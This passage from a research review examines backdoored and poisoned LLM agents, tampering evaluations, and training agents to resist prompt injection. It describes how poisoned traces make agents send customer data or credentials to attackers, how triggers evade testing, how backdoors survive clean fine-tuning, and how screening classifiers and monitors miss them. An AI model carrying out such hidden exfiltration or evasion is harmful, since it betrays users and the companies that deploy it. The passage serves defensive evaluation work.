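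To poison traces directly, the researchers took records of successful customer-service runs, inserted harmless-looking text into a tool's output, and followed it with a call that sent the customer's details elsewhere. The agent then finished the customer's task as usual. In the web version, the trigger was an invisible page element and the harmful action leaked the user's goal. The results for two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on τ-Bench's retail tasks were as follows.

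| Fine-tuning data | 3B model: ASR | 3B model: tasks completed | 7B model: ASR | 7B model: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 9.0% | n/a | 22.6% |
| Clean traces | n/a | 36.8% | n/a | 41.7% |
| 5% poisoned | 47.0% | 33.0% | 99.7% | 35.4% |
| 25% poisoned | 99.7% | 34.5% | 100% | 36.5% |
| 50% poisoned | 100% | 29.6% | 100% | 39.1% |

In this table, every poisoned model did worse than the clean model of its size, by 2 to 7 points, although Boisvert and colleagues conclude that the poisoned models perform as well as clean ones. Each rate has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so most of the individual gaps could be chance, but their consistent direction suggests that the backdoor slightly reduced performance. A company would probably not notice the drop, because it would have no clean version to compare with, and the 7B model still completed far more tasks after poisoned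 fine-tuning than before any fine-tuning.

The ASR rose abruptly with the amount of poison. With 40 poisoned traces among 4,000, the τ-Bench backdoor never worked. It worked 1% of the time with 80 and 97% of the time with 100. A researcher who stopped at 80 would have reported that the model resisted poisoning. On WebArena, the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect was about 225 out of some 45,000, and 454 (1%) gave an ASR of 99.1%.

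The type of trigger also mattered. At a 5% poisoning rate in the web setting, a trigger written in ordinary prose had an ASR of 98.2%, compared with 8.4% for a random string of the same length. Testing only random strings would therefore make poisoning look much harder than it is. It would also miss the more worrying triggers, since reviewers are less likely to notice ordinary prose.

A backdoor can also work on kinds of tasks the attacker didn't train it on. Boisvert and colleagues trained models on retail tasks with 5% of the data poisoned, then tested them on airline tasks. The 7B model took the harmful action in 82% of the airline tasks, and the 3B model did so in 1%. If the company trained its purchasing agent on poisoned procurement data and later used the same model to book travel, the backdoor might still work.

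### From a poisoned environment to a poisoned model

An attacker may not need to supply any training data. Developers often fine-tune a smaller, cheaper model (the student) on traces of a strong model (the teacher) doing a large number of tasks. Anyone who can plant text where the teacher will read it may influence what the student learns.

Suppose a company has a powerful teacher model process a year of old invoices to produce training data for its purchasing agent. One supplier's invoice contains a prompt injection, the teacher follows it, and the wrong payment enters the training data as the correct response. So far, the attack is environment manipulation, and the teacher's weights have not changed. When the company fine-tunes the purchasing agent on that data, the supplier's text helps change the weights of the agent it deploys.

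The probability that a particular injection gets into the training data is

P(poisoned trace) = P(delivery) × P(teacher obeys | delivery) × P(trace passes filters | teacher obeys).

The middle factor is the teacher's attack success rate (ASR) in an ordinary environment test, so a company that collects traces this way has reason to test its teacher against prompt injection even if the teacher never handles a real payment.

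Boisvert and colleagues tried this on both benchmarks. On τ-Bench, they planted the injection in the output of a tool the attacker controls. On WebArena, they planted it in web pages visited by teachers running on Llama 3.1 70B. The web traces then had to pass two filters. One copy of the model wrote a goal that would explain the teacher's actions, and another judged whether the trace made sense. The poisoned traces that passed made up 2.3% of the web training data, compared with 5% on τ-Bench.

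The students were then tested with the same injection. Fine-tuning raised the rate at which they followed it from 17% to 100% on τ-Bench and from 41% to about 92% on WebArena. It also raised their task completion rate from 22.6% to 43.8% on τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16.3% on WebArena.

This experiment is good evidence that an attack on the teacher's environment can leave a lasting fault in the student's weights. It is weaker evidence for a hidden backdoor, because the trigger was the injection itself, with its instructions in plain view. The experiment did not test whether the student would learn to misbehave on seeing a harmless phrase that had appeared next to the injection, which would be harder to detect.

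A student fine-tuned on clean traces from the same teacher would be a better comparison than the student before fine-tuning, because it would show how much of the increase came from the poison. Before fine-tuning, the student completes 0.6% of its tasks, so it may fail to carry out an attacker's instruction because it is bad at using web pages. Training on clean traces alone could have made it more able to obey.

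### Screening the data and watching the agent

A careful developer would screen the traces before training on them. Boisvert and colleagues tried four safety classifiers on the directly poisoned data, and none caught more than 8% of the poisoned examples. The classifier that caught the most also flagged 52% of the clean τ-Bench examples, apparently because customer-service conversations contain many addresses and card numbers.

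Traces from the poisoned environment should be easier to catch, since they contain an injection. One classifier, AprielGuard, flagged 69% of the poisoned web examples and no clean ones. The researchers calculate that this would leave 372 poisoned examples, more than the 225 that had some effect in the earlier experiment, and conclude that the attack remains extremely realistic. But they did not retrain the student on the filtered data, and the earlier experiment used a different trigger, which only began to work at 225 examples. The remaining examples might well produce a much weaker backdoor.

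Screening the running agent with two lightweight classifiers made little difference. In the web tests on a directly poisoned model, the attack success rate fell from 100% to about 95%. Boisvert and colleagues then asked three versions of GPT-5 to judge the agent's behaviour, with these results.

| Judge | WebArena: attacks caught | WebArena: false alarms | τ-Bench: attacks caught | τ-Bench: false alarms |
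|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |

GPT-5 mini was an almost perfect defence on WebArena. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the poor results on τ-Bench to context, because sending data to an outside address is suspicious only in light of what the user asked for. That may be so, but they also gave the judge different instructions on the two benchmarks. The WebArena instructions told it to look for attempts to smuggle out data, and the τ-Bench instructions did not, even though the τ-Bench attack stole customer data. Running both benchmarks with the same instructions would show how much this mattered.

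They also tried *Watch the Weights*, a defence that compares the model's weights before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions in which they changed, and flags inputs that activate those directions unusually strongly. It caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of ordinary τ-Bench tasks and all the ordinary WebArena ones, so its perfect detection rate doesn't show that it can tell triggered tasks from ordinary ones. This seems to be because the examples used to define normal behaviour were mostly of a different kind from the test tasks. A company would have the same problem unless it had plenty of clean data that closely matched the agent's real work.

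### Later training on clean data

Suppose the company downloads a model with a backdoor and fine-tunes it on its own verified invoices. If fine-tuning removed the backdoor, the company could use weights from a provider it doesn't trust. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that such fine-tuning removes most of the backdoor, although early results suggested that the backdoor survives.

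| Experiment | Clean training | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, operating-system and shopping agents | A small set of added weights, trained on 30% of the original data | 92–100% | 90–100% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-Bench | All weights, on 1,000 to 5,000 examples | About 100% | Above 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, WebArena | All weights, on a clean version of the original data | 100% | 100% |
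| Zhan and colleagues, coding agents | 3,000 updates on 5,000 clean traces | 100% | 7–20% |

The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement. On τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues' longest run training all the weights on clean data made only about 300 updates, at a tenth of the learning rate they used to implant the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues made ten times as many updates. But this can't easily explain the WebArena result, where the attack success rate didn't fall even though the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data. The studies also used different models, tasks and triggers. No one has yet varied these factors one at a time, so a company can't assume that its own fine-tuning will work as well as fine-tuning did in the coding experiment.

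Zhan and colleagues explain the erosion with a short calculation. Let L_b be the model's loss on backdoor examples, which is low when the model reliably takes the harmful action, and L_c its loss on clean examples. One small step of clean training at learning rate η changes the backdoor loss approximately as follows:

L_b after ≈ L_b before − η (∇L_b · ∇L_c).

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, so clean training raises L_b and weakens the backdoor. If they are unrelated, the dot product is near zero and the backdoor stays as it was. A backdoor should therefore last longer if it starts out strong (low L_b) and if its gradient doesn't oppose the clean-training gradient. Zhan and colleagues compared models that differed mainly in one of these properties and found that each property was associated with a higher ASR after clean training.

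An attacker can make a backdoor more likely to survive clean fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues further adjusted backdoored models before handing them to a hypothetical developer, without using any of the developer's data. After clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 74% instead of 20% for the 7B model, and 37% instead of 7% for the 30B model. A persistence test on a simple backdoor therefore gives only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, as do environment tests with fixed payloads.

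Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards the model for completing tasks. Boisvert and colleagues predicted that this would not remove a backdoor, since a backdoored agent still completes its tasks and earns the reward. The main tests by Zhan and colleagues are consistent with this prediction, as reinforcement learning changed the ASR by at most two percentage points. In another test, the 30B model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%, but that is six more successes in 100 trials and could be chance.

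These models had a low rate of false activations, but a loss of ability could still make them conspicuous. The 30B model solved 33.7% of a standard set of software problems before Zhan and colleagues implanted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards. Clean training did not restore its ability. A developer who ran that benchmark would probably reject the model without suspecting a backdoor. The 7B model solved none of the problems at first and 9% at the end, so its backdoor would have been much easier to overlook.

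### Leaked data and delayed triggers

Some recent work uses triggers that ordinary users will supply without knowing it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who publishes a model specialised for one profession, such as caregiving or video streaming. The trigger is one or more terms that people in that profession naturally use. When a request contains the trigger, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker disguised as a search query, and it also answers the user's question.

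Zhang and Pei tested this attack, Back-Reveal, on three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Its attack success rate ranged from 94.3% to 98.8%, and the models' scores on a general conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%. On 5,000 ordinary requests from outside the profession, single-word triggers falsely activated the backdoor about 1% of the time, and longer combinations did so 0.1–0.3% of the time.

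Those false activations can help a company that records its agent's tool calls detect the backdoor without knowing the trigger. At a rate of 0.1%, a thousand independent test runs would have a 63% chance of including at least one false activation. Reading the agent's answers would not reveal the backdoor, because the agent answers normally while it leaks the data.

The defences that Zhang and Pei tested did not stop the attack. They inspect text coming into the agent, whereas the stolen data leaves in the arguments of a tool call. Zhang and Pei recommend restricting the addresses an agent can contact, checking tool calls for disguised data, and not letting one agent both read private memory and send requests to any address. These measures fit the attack well, but Zhang and Pei did not test them. Their estimate of how much data would leak over a long conversation comes from a formula, not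 from real or simulated users.

*Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) summarises SilentCall, another experiment from 2026, in its review of earlier work. The SilentCall agent behaves correctly until the system date reaches a chosen year, which triggers the backdoor. From then on, it adds a second tool call to the legitimate one and sends out the company's credentials. It did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, never mentioned it to the user, and passed standard alignment benchmarks.

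Haryati and Zychlinski report that SilentCall's creators also found three checks that catch it. Monitoring tool calls while the agent runs reveals the extra call. Sampling the model's output at a high temperature, which makes unlikely responses more common, can expose the hidden behaviour before the date arrives. Auditing the distribution of the model's weights can also reveal it. Monitoring is probably the most practical check for the purchasing agent, since it doesn't require access to the weights or a guess about the trigger. But it helps only once the backdoor has fired, so the monitor has to block the call rather than just record it.

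Haryati and Zychlinski trained a model whose backdoor activated when a certain kind of tool was available, so the model would have seemed harmless in a plain chat test. A company should therefore test a downloaded model in the same software, and with the same tools, that it will use in production.

### The chance of meeting a trigger

Ordinary testing misses most backdoors because the tester is unlikely to come across the trigger. If the trigger occurs in a fraction q of the agent's normal inputs, and the test inputs are an independent random sample of these, then

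P(at least one triggered run in n) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a trigger appears in 1 of 10,000 inputs, 1,000 test runs have about a 9.5% chance of including it. The company would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. But if the purchasing agent handled 10,000 invoices a month, it would encounter the trigger about once a month in normal use.

Even when a run contains the trigger, the backdoor must also fire and the tester must notice. If it fires with probability s and the tester notices with probability d, then q in the formula becomes q × s × d. The backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' 7B model fired only 20% of the time after clean training. At that rate, even if the tester notices every harmful action, 1,000 runs would have only a 2% chance of exposing the backdoor with the 1-in-10,000 trigger. Partly removing a backdoor therefore makes it harder to find as well as less harmful.

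The more often an attacker wants the backdoor to work, the greater the chance of discovery they have to accept. Back-Reveal's triggers are words that its intended victims use all the time, so even a short trial with real users would probably set it off, though the trial would find the backdoor only if someone inspected the tool calls. If the attacker instead chooses a reference number that never appears on an honest invoice, q is zero in ordinary data, and no number of ordinary runs will find the backdoor.

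The same is true of SilentCall before the chosen year. In that case, the tester can change the date the agent sees and rerun the same tasks. A tester can systematically vary the date, available tools and document type without changing the weights. This is a much better use of 1,000 runs than repeating typical invoices, although it won't find an arbitrary trigger string.

When researchers implant the backdoor themselves, they know the trigger and can put it in every test, so q is 1. *Malice in Agentland* reports an ASR of 99% under this condition, but a company that doesn't know the trigger could still run thousands of tests on such a model and find nothing wrong.

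### The attacker behind a backdoor

An implanted backdoor models the threat from a dishonest provider of data or weights rather than from a stranger who writes a web page. In the attack on the teacher's environment, the stranger succeeds only because the developer trains on a record of the teacher's visit. A company that buys a hosted model and never trains it can rule out poisoning of its own traces, but it still relies on the provider to have kept the model's training data clean.

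Triggers in invoices often require the attacker to have a second kind of access, beyond supplying the model's weights. If the trigger is a feature that no legitimate invoice has, someone must send the company an invoice that has it. The provider of the weights could pose as a supplier or work with one. If the trigger is a date or a common phrase, the attacker needs no further access once the company has installed the model. The two cases need separate risk estimates, even if the backdoors have the same attack success rate (ASR).

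The company could delete a poisoned memory record, but removing a backdoor from the weights requires replacing the model or retraining it, which may not work. A fine-tuned test model may also differ from the company's own agent in ways unrelated to the backdoor, so its attack success rate (ASR) doesn't directly apply to that agent.

Even an attack success rate of 99% shows that an attacker can implant a backdoor, not how common backdoors are. That depends on how many providers are dishonest, which experiments on deliberately poisoned models can't measure.

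## Fine-tuning that weakens or strengthens an agent's resistance

A researcher who implants a backdoor chooses what the model will do wrong. Fine-tuning can also make a model easier or harder to misuse in general.

### Tampering as a test

Tampering means changing a model's weights, or the activations it computes while running, to find out what the model is capable of. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared tampering with attacks through the model's input. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model. Unlearning is further training meant to remove one kind of knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone cause harm. They used multiple-choice questions to measure how much of this knowledge the model could still use. They saved eight versions for each method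 and added one that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 models.

They attacked each model in 11 ways. Five attacks added text to the questions. The other six changed the model itself: two disturbed its activations, one deleted some of its weights, one fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers. The fine-tuning was light, with at most 16 updates and 128 examples. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly by the original model and by the best version from four of the eight methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

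| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The input attacks recovered little of the knowledge, while tampering recovered most of it for every method here except TAR, and the TAR model could barely write fluent text. The unlearning had apparently hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. The models might have learned some answers anew from training on biology papers, but a single update on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and one update is unlikely to teach that much.

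On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied an input attack whose details it kept from the other authors, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning attacks tend to give a conservative estimate, meaning that they usually overstate how successful an input attack will be, which testers would normally prefer to understating it.

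This isn't guaranteed, however. On the original model, the best input attack beat the best tampering attack by four points, and testing six input attacks doesn't rule out a seventh that does better.

The other tampering attacks were more useful for prediction. Models that were vulnerable to disturbed activations, deleted weights or fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also tended to be vulnerable to input attacks. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict a model's worst result under input attacks. Including tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. This gain is modest, and the 65 models are far from independent, since all descend from one chat model and many are successive versions of each other. In a smaller experiment on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to be more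 effective than input attacks, but there were too few models to establish a correlation.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, tested a wider range of models, applying nine tampering attacks to 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tried 40 training configurations for each pair of model and attack, and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers to harmful requests without lowering the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack, including five that had received extra defensive training.

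The limit on lost ability matters because heavy fine-tuning can produce a model that agrees to any request but does few tasks well. Without the limit, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59%. Defences can also reduce ability. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

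Both studies mostly concern chat models and harmful knowledge or requests. Neither tested an agent that hostile text had hijacked, so applying their results to the purchasing agent is an inference.

### Which attackers can change the weights

Anyone can download and fine-tune a model with open weights, so tampering tests reproduce what a real attacker can do. The same is true of a model whose weights leak or that customers can fine-tune through the provider's service. Che and colleagues point out that Meta reportedly released Llama 2 and Llama 3 without this kind of test.

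But an attacker who downloads a model changes only their own copy. This is a serious concern if they want help with a weapon, but a supplier who strips the safeguards from their own copy of the purchasing agent's model does not change the one the company runs. For the purchasing agent, tampering directly reproduces only the attacks of someone who provides the company's weights or can alter them.

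For a hosted model that outsiders can't fine-tune, tampering gives at most indirect evidence about what hostile inputs could do. Che and colleagues defend this use by comparing it to structural engineering, where designers make buildings strong enough to hold several times the expected load. The comparison is imperfect because a heavier load is more of the same stress, while fine-tuning differs in kind from hostile text. Fine-tuning may bring out abilities that no input to the original weights could, and the test would then overstate the risk.

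How much this objection matters depends on whether the two kinds of attack exploit the same weaknesses. In the unlearning experiments, three factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked on different models, which suggests considerable overlap. But the two biology fine-tuning attacks differed from the rest, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that tampering and input attacks may work through different mechanisms.

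Fine-tuning is also a less useful test for hijacking than for unlearning. Unlearning is supposed to remove an ability, so it is informative when a few updates restore it. The purchasing agent, however, must be able to make payments. A researcher could almost certainly fine-tune it to send them to the wrong account, much as others have trained backdoors into agents, but the resulting upper estimate of the supplier's attack success rate (ASR), nearly 100%, would be too cautious to help.

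It would be more informative to compare models by how much training it takes to undo their resistance to injections. The amount of training matters for refusals. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster on Qwen3-8B against a weak attack, limited to 64 updates and 2% harmful data, and it lowered the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, the score was still at least 0.82. A provider that screens the data its customers upload might be able to limit an attacker to something like the weak attack, but nobody can impose that limit on a downloaded model.

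### Ordinary training on agent tasks

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards without the developer intending it. Li and colleagues had found this in instruction-following models, and Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026) found it in agents in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned five models on harmless examples of agents browsing the web or writing code, then gave them ordinary and harmful tasks. The table shows some results from before and after fine-tuning.

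| Model and kind of work | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 32.9% → 64.4% | 26.0% → 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 49.3% → 60.3% | 2.7% → 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

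Every model carried out more harmful tasks after fine-tuning. Some of the increase may reflect greater competence, since an agent that can hardly use a website can't do much harm on one. Llama's coding results are harder to explain this way, because it carried out 23 percentage points more of the harmful tasks but completed no more of the ordinary ones. Fine-tuning often reduced refusals, but Qwen refused more harmful web tasks than before.

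Hahm and colleagues trace the lost refusals to the first few words of the model's response. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals in the web test began with "I cannot". The training examples taught it to begin with an action instead. When the researchers forced every response to begin with "I can't", the fine-tuned agent refused every harmful web task, but it completed only 10.3% of ordinary ones, down from 22.4%. A longer opening, which they found by automated search, restored many of the refusals with a much smaller drop in ordinary tasks completed.

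These harmful requests came from users, not from instructions hidden in an invoice. The explanation may not apply to such injections, because an agent that reads one should ignore it and continue the user's task rather than refuse.

ToolHazard provides some mixed evidence about injections. Mou and colleagues compared their hardened models with models that had apparently received similar training on the same kinds of task without attacks. This ordinary training raised the attack success rate on their benchmark from 25.1% to 32.4% for Qwen3-4B, but lowered it from 36.1% to 19.3% for Qwen3-8B. The smaller model also became much better at its tasks, so it may have become better at carrying out the attacker's tasks too. A developer could not have predicted from the training data alone whether the attack success rate would rise or fall.

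If the company fine-tunes its purchasing agent on verified invoices, it therefore can't rely on its own tests of the original model or on those the provider published. It has to test the checkpoint (the saved set of weights) that it will deploy. Even compressing the weights can change the result. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) stored Qwen3.6-27B at 8-bit precision and ran it with software suited to a single graphics card. Its attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 26.9% to 11.2%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of compression from that of the software, but a company that deploys both changes should test them together.

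### Training a model to ignore injections

*SecPO* is mainly about hardening. It builds on Meta-SecAlign, an earlier method that trains a model on pairs of good and bad responses to the same injected text.

To make a training example, the developer takes an ordinary request with accompanying data, such as a question about a document, and copies an unrelated instruction into the data. The good response is what the original model writes for the request without the added instruction, and the bad response is what it writes when given that instruction directly. No person has to label the responses. The software running the model also marks the data as untrusted, so that the model can learn to treat it differently from the user's request.

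Training then makes the good response more likely relative to the bad one. Let g(x) be the logarithm of the good response's probability minus that of the bad response, when the model reads input x. Write g_θ for the model in training and g₀ for the original. Meta-SecAlign minimises

−log σ(β[g_θ(injected) − g₀(injected)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison with the original model counts. The loss is small when the new model prefers the good response by much more than the original did.

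Chen and colleagues argue that this comparison is too easy. The original model is insecure, so on injected text it may well prefer the bad response, and a new model can look good by beating a very low standard. SecPO compares the new model with the original's behaviour *before* the injection:

−log σ(β[g_θ(injected) − g₀(clean)]).

In a made-up example, the original model has g₀ = 10 on the clean text and −4 on the injected text, the new model has g_θ = 6, and β is 0.1. Meta-SecAlign's bracket is 6 − (−4) = 10, so the example counts as largely solved. SecPO's bracket is 6 − 10 = −4, which makes the example's gradient about 2.2 times as large. SecPO therefore concentrates training on the examples in which the injection most changed the original model's preference.

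The researchers also replaced Meta-SecAlign's simple injected instructions with stronger ones. For each example, an automated attacker made 240 attempts against the current version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which then trained on the most successful attempt. They reused these injections to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The table compares the resulting model with the original and with one they trained by the Meta-SecAlign method.

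| Test | Original | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attack: ASR | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, up to 800 attempts per case: ASR | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTap, fixed attacks: ASR | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo, no attack: tasks completed | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn, no attack: tasks completed | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| DTap, under attack: tasks completed | 65.8% | 70.0% | 74.5% |

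Meta-SecAlign offered almost no protection against a persistent attacker, although it looks almost completely effective against AgentDojo's fixed attack. An attacker with 800 attempts succeeded in 63 of 80 cases against it, compared with 65 against the original model. Against the model trained with SecPO, the attacker succeeded in seven cases, or 8.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 17% if the cases were independent. The AgentDojo tests repeated the user's request in the prompt, so the scores describe each model together with that small extra defence.

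Both changes contributed. On a separate test of instruction following, the same kind of attacker succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 93.7% of cases. Training with the stronger injections reduced this to 60.9%, and changing the loss as well reduced it to 13.3%.

Most of the attacks that still worked presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful DTap attacks, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might not have noticed the attack. Chen and colleagues expect false information that contains no instruction to cause trouble. For example, a model that has learned to ignore planted instructions might still pay a plausible invoice with the wrong account number.

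### When training and test share a source

A hardened model can do well on a test because it has learned to resist attacks, or because it has learned to recognise the ones in the test. These explanations are hard to tell apart when the same system generates the attacks for both training and testing.

ToolHazard uses language models to invent a working environment, such as a hospital billing system, write tasks for it, find text fields that the agent will read, and plant instructions there. Mou and colleagues used 60 of these environments for training and 28 others for testing. But the same generator wrote both sets, and both used the same six standard wordings around the attacker's goal. Both sets also include an environment called EcommerceProductReviewSystem, although the two may be different programs. The attacker adds its text to the end of a field, so a model could do better on the test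 by learning to distrust the last lines of any record. That would not help if a supplier put malicious instructions in the middle of an invoice.

Suppose a share s of the test attacks resembles the training attacks. Then

reported ASR = s × ASR on familiar attacks + (1 − s) × ASR on new attacks.

If 2% of familiar attacks and 40% of new ones succeed against a hardened agent, the overall success rate in a test where 90% of the attacks are familiar will be 5.8%. A supplier who writes a new attack would succeed about seven times as often.

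To check for part of this problem, Mou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three of the six wordings and tested it on the other three.

| Training | ASR on the three held-out wordings | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 65.6% |
| Tasks without attacks | 28.8% | 72.0% |
| Tasks with the other three wordings | 26.9% | 73.3% |
| Tasks with all six wordings | 25.5% | 74.6% |

Training on the test wordings lowered the attack success rate by only 1.5 points, so the overlap inflated this score very little. More surprisingly, training without any attacks produced over 80% of the improvement that Mou and colleagues credit to training on the other three wordings. A developer who compared only the first and third rows would greatly overestimate how much the model had learned from the attack examples. The experiment also keeps the same generator, so it can't show whether the model learned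 other patterns in the generator's output, such as where the payload appears.

An independently built benchmark is a better check, but it may also share attacks with the training data. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time against the hardened Qwen3-8B and 27.1% of the time against the model apparently trained without attacks. This gap is much larger than on ToolHazard's own benchmark, where the rates were 18.1% and 19.3%. However, one of the six attack wordings used in training is almost identical to the generic message that AgentDojo uses as its standard attack. If Mou and colleagues ran AgentDojo with that message, the hardened model had already seen nearly the same wording, even though the environments were new to it, and some of the nine-point gap may come from recognizing that wording.

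### Keeping the test separate

A fair test of a hardened agent needs tasks and payload locations that were not in its training, and attacks developed against the new weights.

Chen and colleagues did well on the first of these requirements. They trained the model on short instruction-following examples and tested it as an agent carrying out long tasks with tools, so it could not have learned the answers from similar tasks in training.

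Sakib and colleagues found that a model can resist attacks in tool outputs and still obey the same text in a tool's description, so it matters whether training carries over to new places. SecPO's training used only text, but the hardened model also resisted instructions written into images. An attacker with 1,600 attempts never achieved any of three goals against it, while succeeding 77–100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. This is encouraging evidence that the training carries over. However, in the agent tests, the software marked everything an attacker could write as untrusted. If the purchasing agent's software puts tool descriptions among its trusted instructions, the model will lack the marking it learned to use, and the company should test attacks in tool descriptions separately.

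The last requirement is the easiest to miss, because rerunning an old set of attacks takes little effort. The hardened model's 7.6% on DTap, for example, comes from attacks developed against GPT-5.1. In other tests, Chen and colleagues met this requirement by running new searches against each hardened model and training a separate PISmith attacker for each. They also did not test with the search method used in training.

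Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSafeEvo*, show how much results on old and new attacks can differ. They trained an attacker and a defender together, both starting from Qwen3-8B. The attacker writes whole scenarios, including the user's request, the tools and their outputs. A judging model gives the defender one point for staying safe and one for doing the legitimate work, and subtracts a point for each failure. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score, so each side learns from the other's progress.

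On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded against the finished defender 6.2% of the time, down from 22.2% against the original model. On new scenarios from the finished attacker, which had trained against earlier versions of the defender, they succeeded 49.8% of the time, down from 92.6% against the original model. The AgentDojo results aren't directly comparable with these, because the attacker's scenarios also include harmful user requests and false information. But a company that saw only the AgentDojo results would have little idea that an attacker could still succeed in about half of the new scenarios.

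Even 49.8% may be too low for that kind of attack, because the attacker's training stopped when the defender's did. To find out, a tester could freeze the defender's weights and keep training the attacker until it stops improving. Training a new attacker from a different starting point would be an even better test, since an attacker trained alongside the defender may rely on patterns the defender has already learned to resist.

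### Utility beside attack success

The results of each of these tests also have to include how much legitimate work the agent still does. Wang and colleagues tried several versions of their training that differed in how they weighted the scenarios. In one version, they applied the weighting only to the attacker's updates.

| Model | Agent-SafetyBench: ASR | MCP Security Bench: ASR | ALFWorld: tasks completed | ToolHop: questions answered correctly |
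|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting for attacker only | 14.1% | 28.5% | 29.1% | 40.8% |
| Weighting for both | 17.8% | 31.3% | 43.7% | 48.0% |

A developer who looked only at attack success would choose the version with weighting for the attacker only, which completes a third fewer of the household planning tasks in ALFWorld than the other hardened version. This difference is clear only when the two hardened versions are compared with each other, because neither fell far below the original model, which completed 30.3% of the tasks.

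Utility tests also need tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads. A model that learns to ignore instructions in documents can end up ignoring legitimate information too, and a benchmark of simple requests may not reveal this. AgentDyn, one of the benchmarks in the SecPO comparison, has 60 tasks in which the agent's next step depends on the data it finds. In one, the agent must look up the rating of some shoes and buy a different pair if the rating is too low. The SecPO model completed 43 of the 60, the same as before hardening. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 completed 42 and GPT-5.5 completed 50, and they attribute much of Opus's shortfall to excessive refusals. An equivalent test for the purchasing agent would include an invoice that legitimately changes the payment date or corrects an earlier amount. An agent that resists hostile invoices by ignoring all invoices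 would fail this test.

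## How environment tests produce wrong numbers

An environment test can finish without an error message and still report a badly wrong attack success rate (ASR). The harness, the software that sets up and scores each trial, may never deliver the payload, or may count ordinary work as a successful attack. Two audits from 2026 traced errors like these in detail. Shaw examined a benchmark for indirect prompt injection without naming it, and Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, examined their own experiment. Each audit covers a single set of tests, so they show how such errors arise but not how common they are.

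### Payloads that never arrive

In the benchmark that Shaw audited, each attack had a text field for the payload's location, but the harness recognised only four exact values. For any other value, it planted nothing, gave no warning, and ran the agent on a shared environment's default content. This happened with 39 of the 43 payloads (91%). The harness still counted every run as an attack trial, so a supposedly varied set of attacks mostly tested one crude payload repeatedly.

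An error like this can easily hide a weakness. Suppose the company tests its purchasing agent on 43 hostile invoices, and a fault in the harness replaces 39 of them with ordinary ones. Even if the agent obeys all four remaining payloads, the measured ASR is 9.3%.

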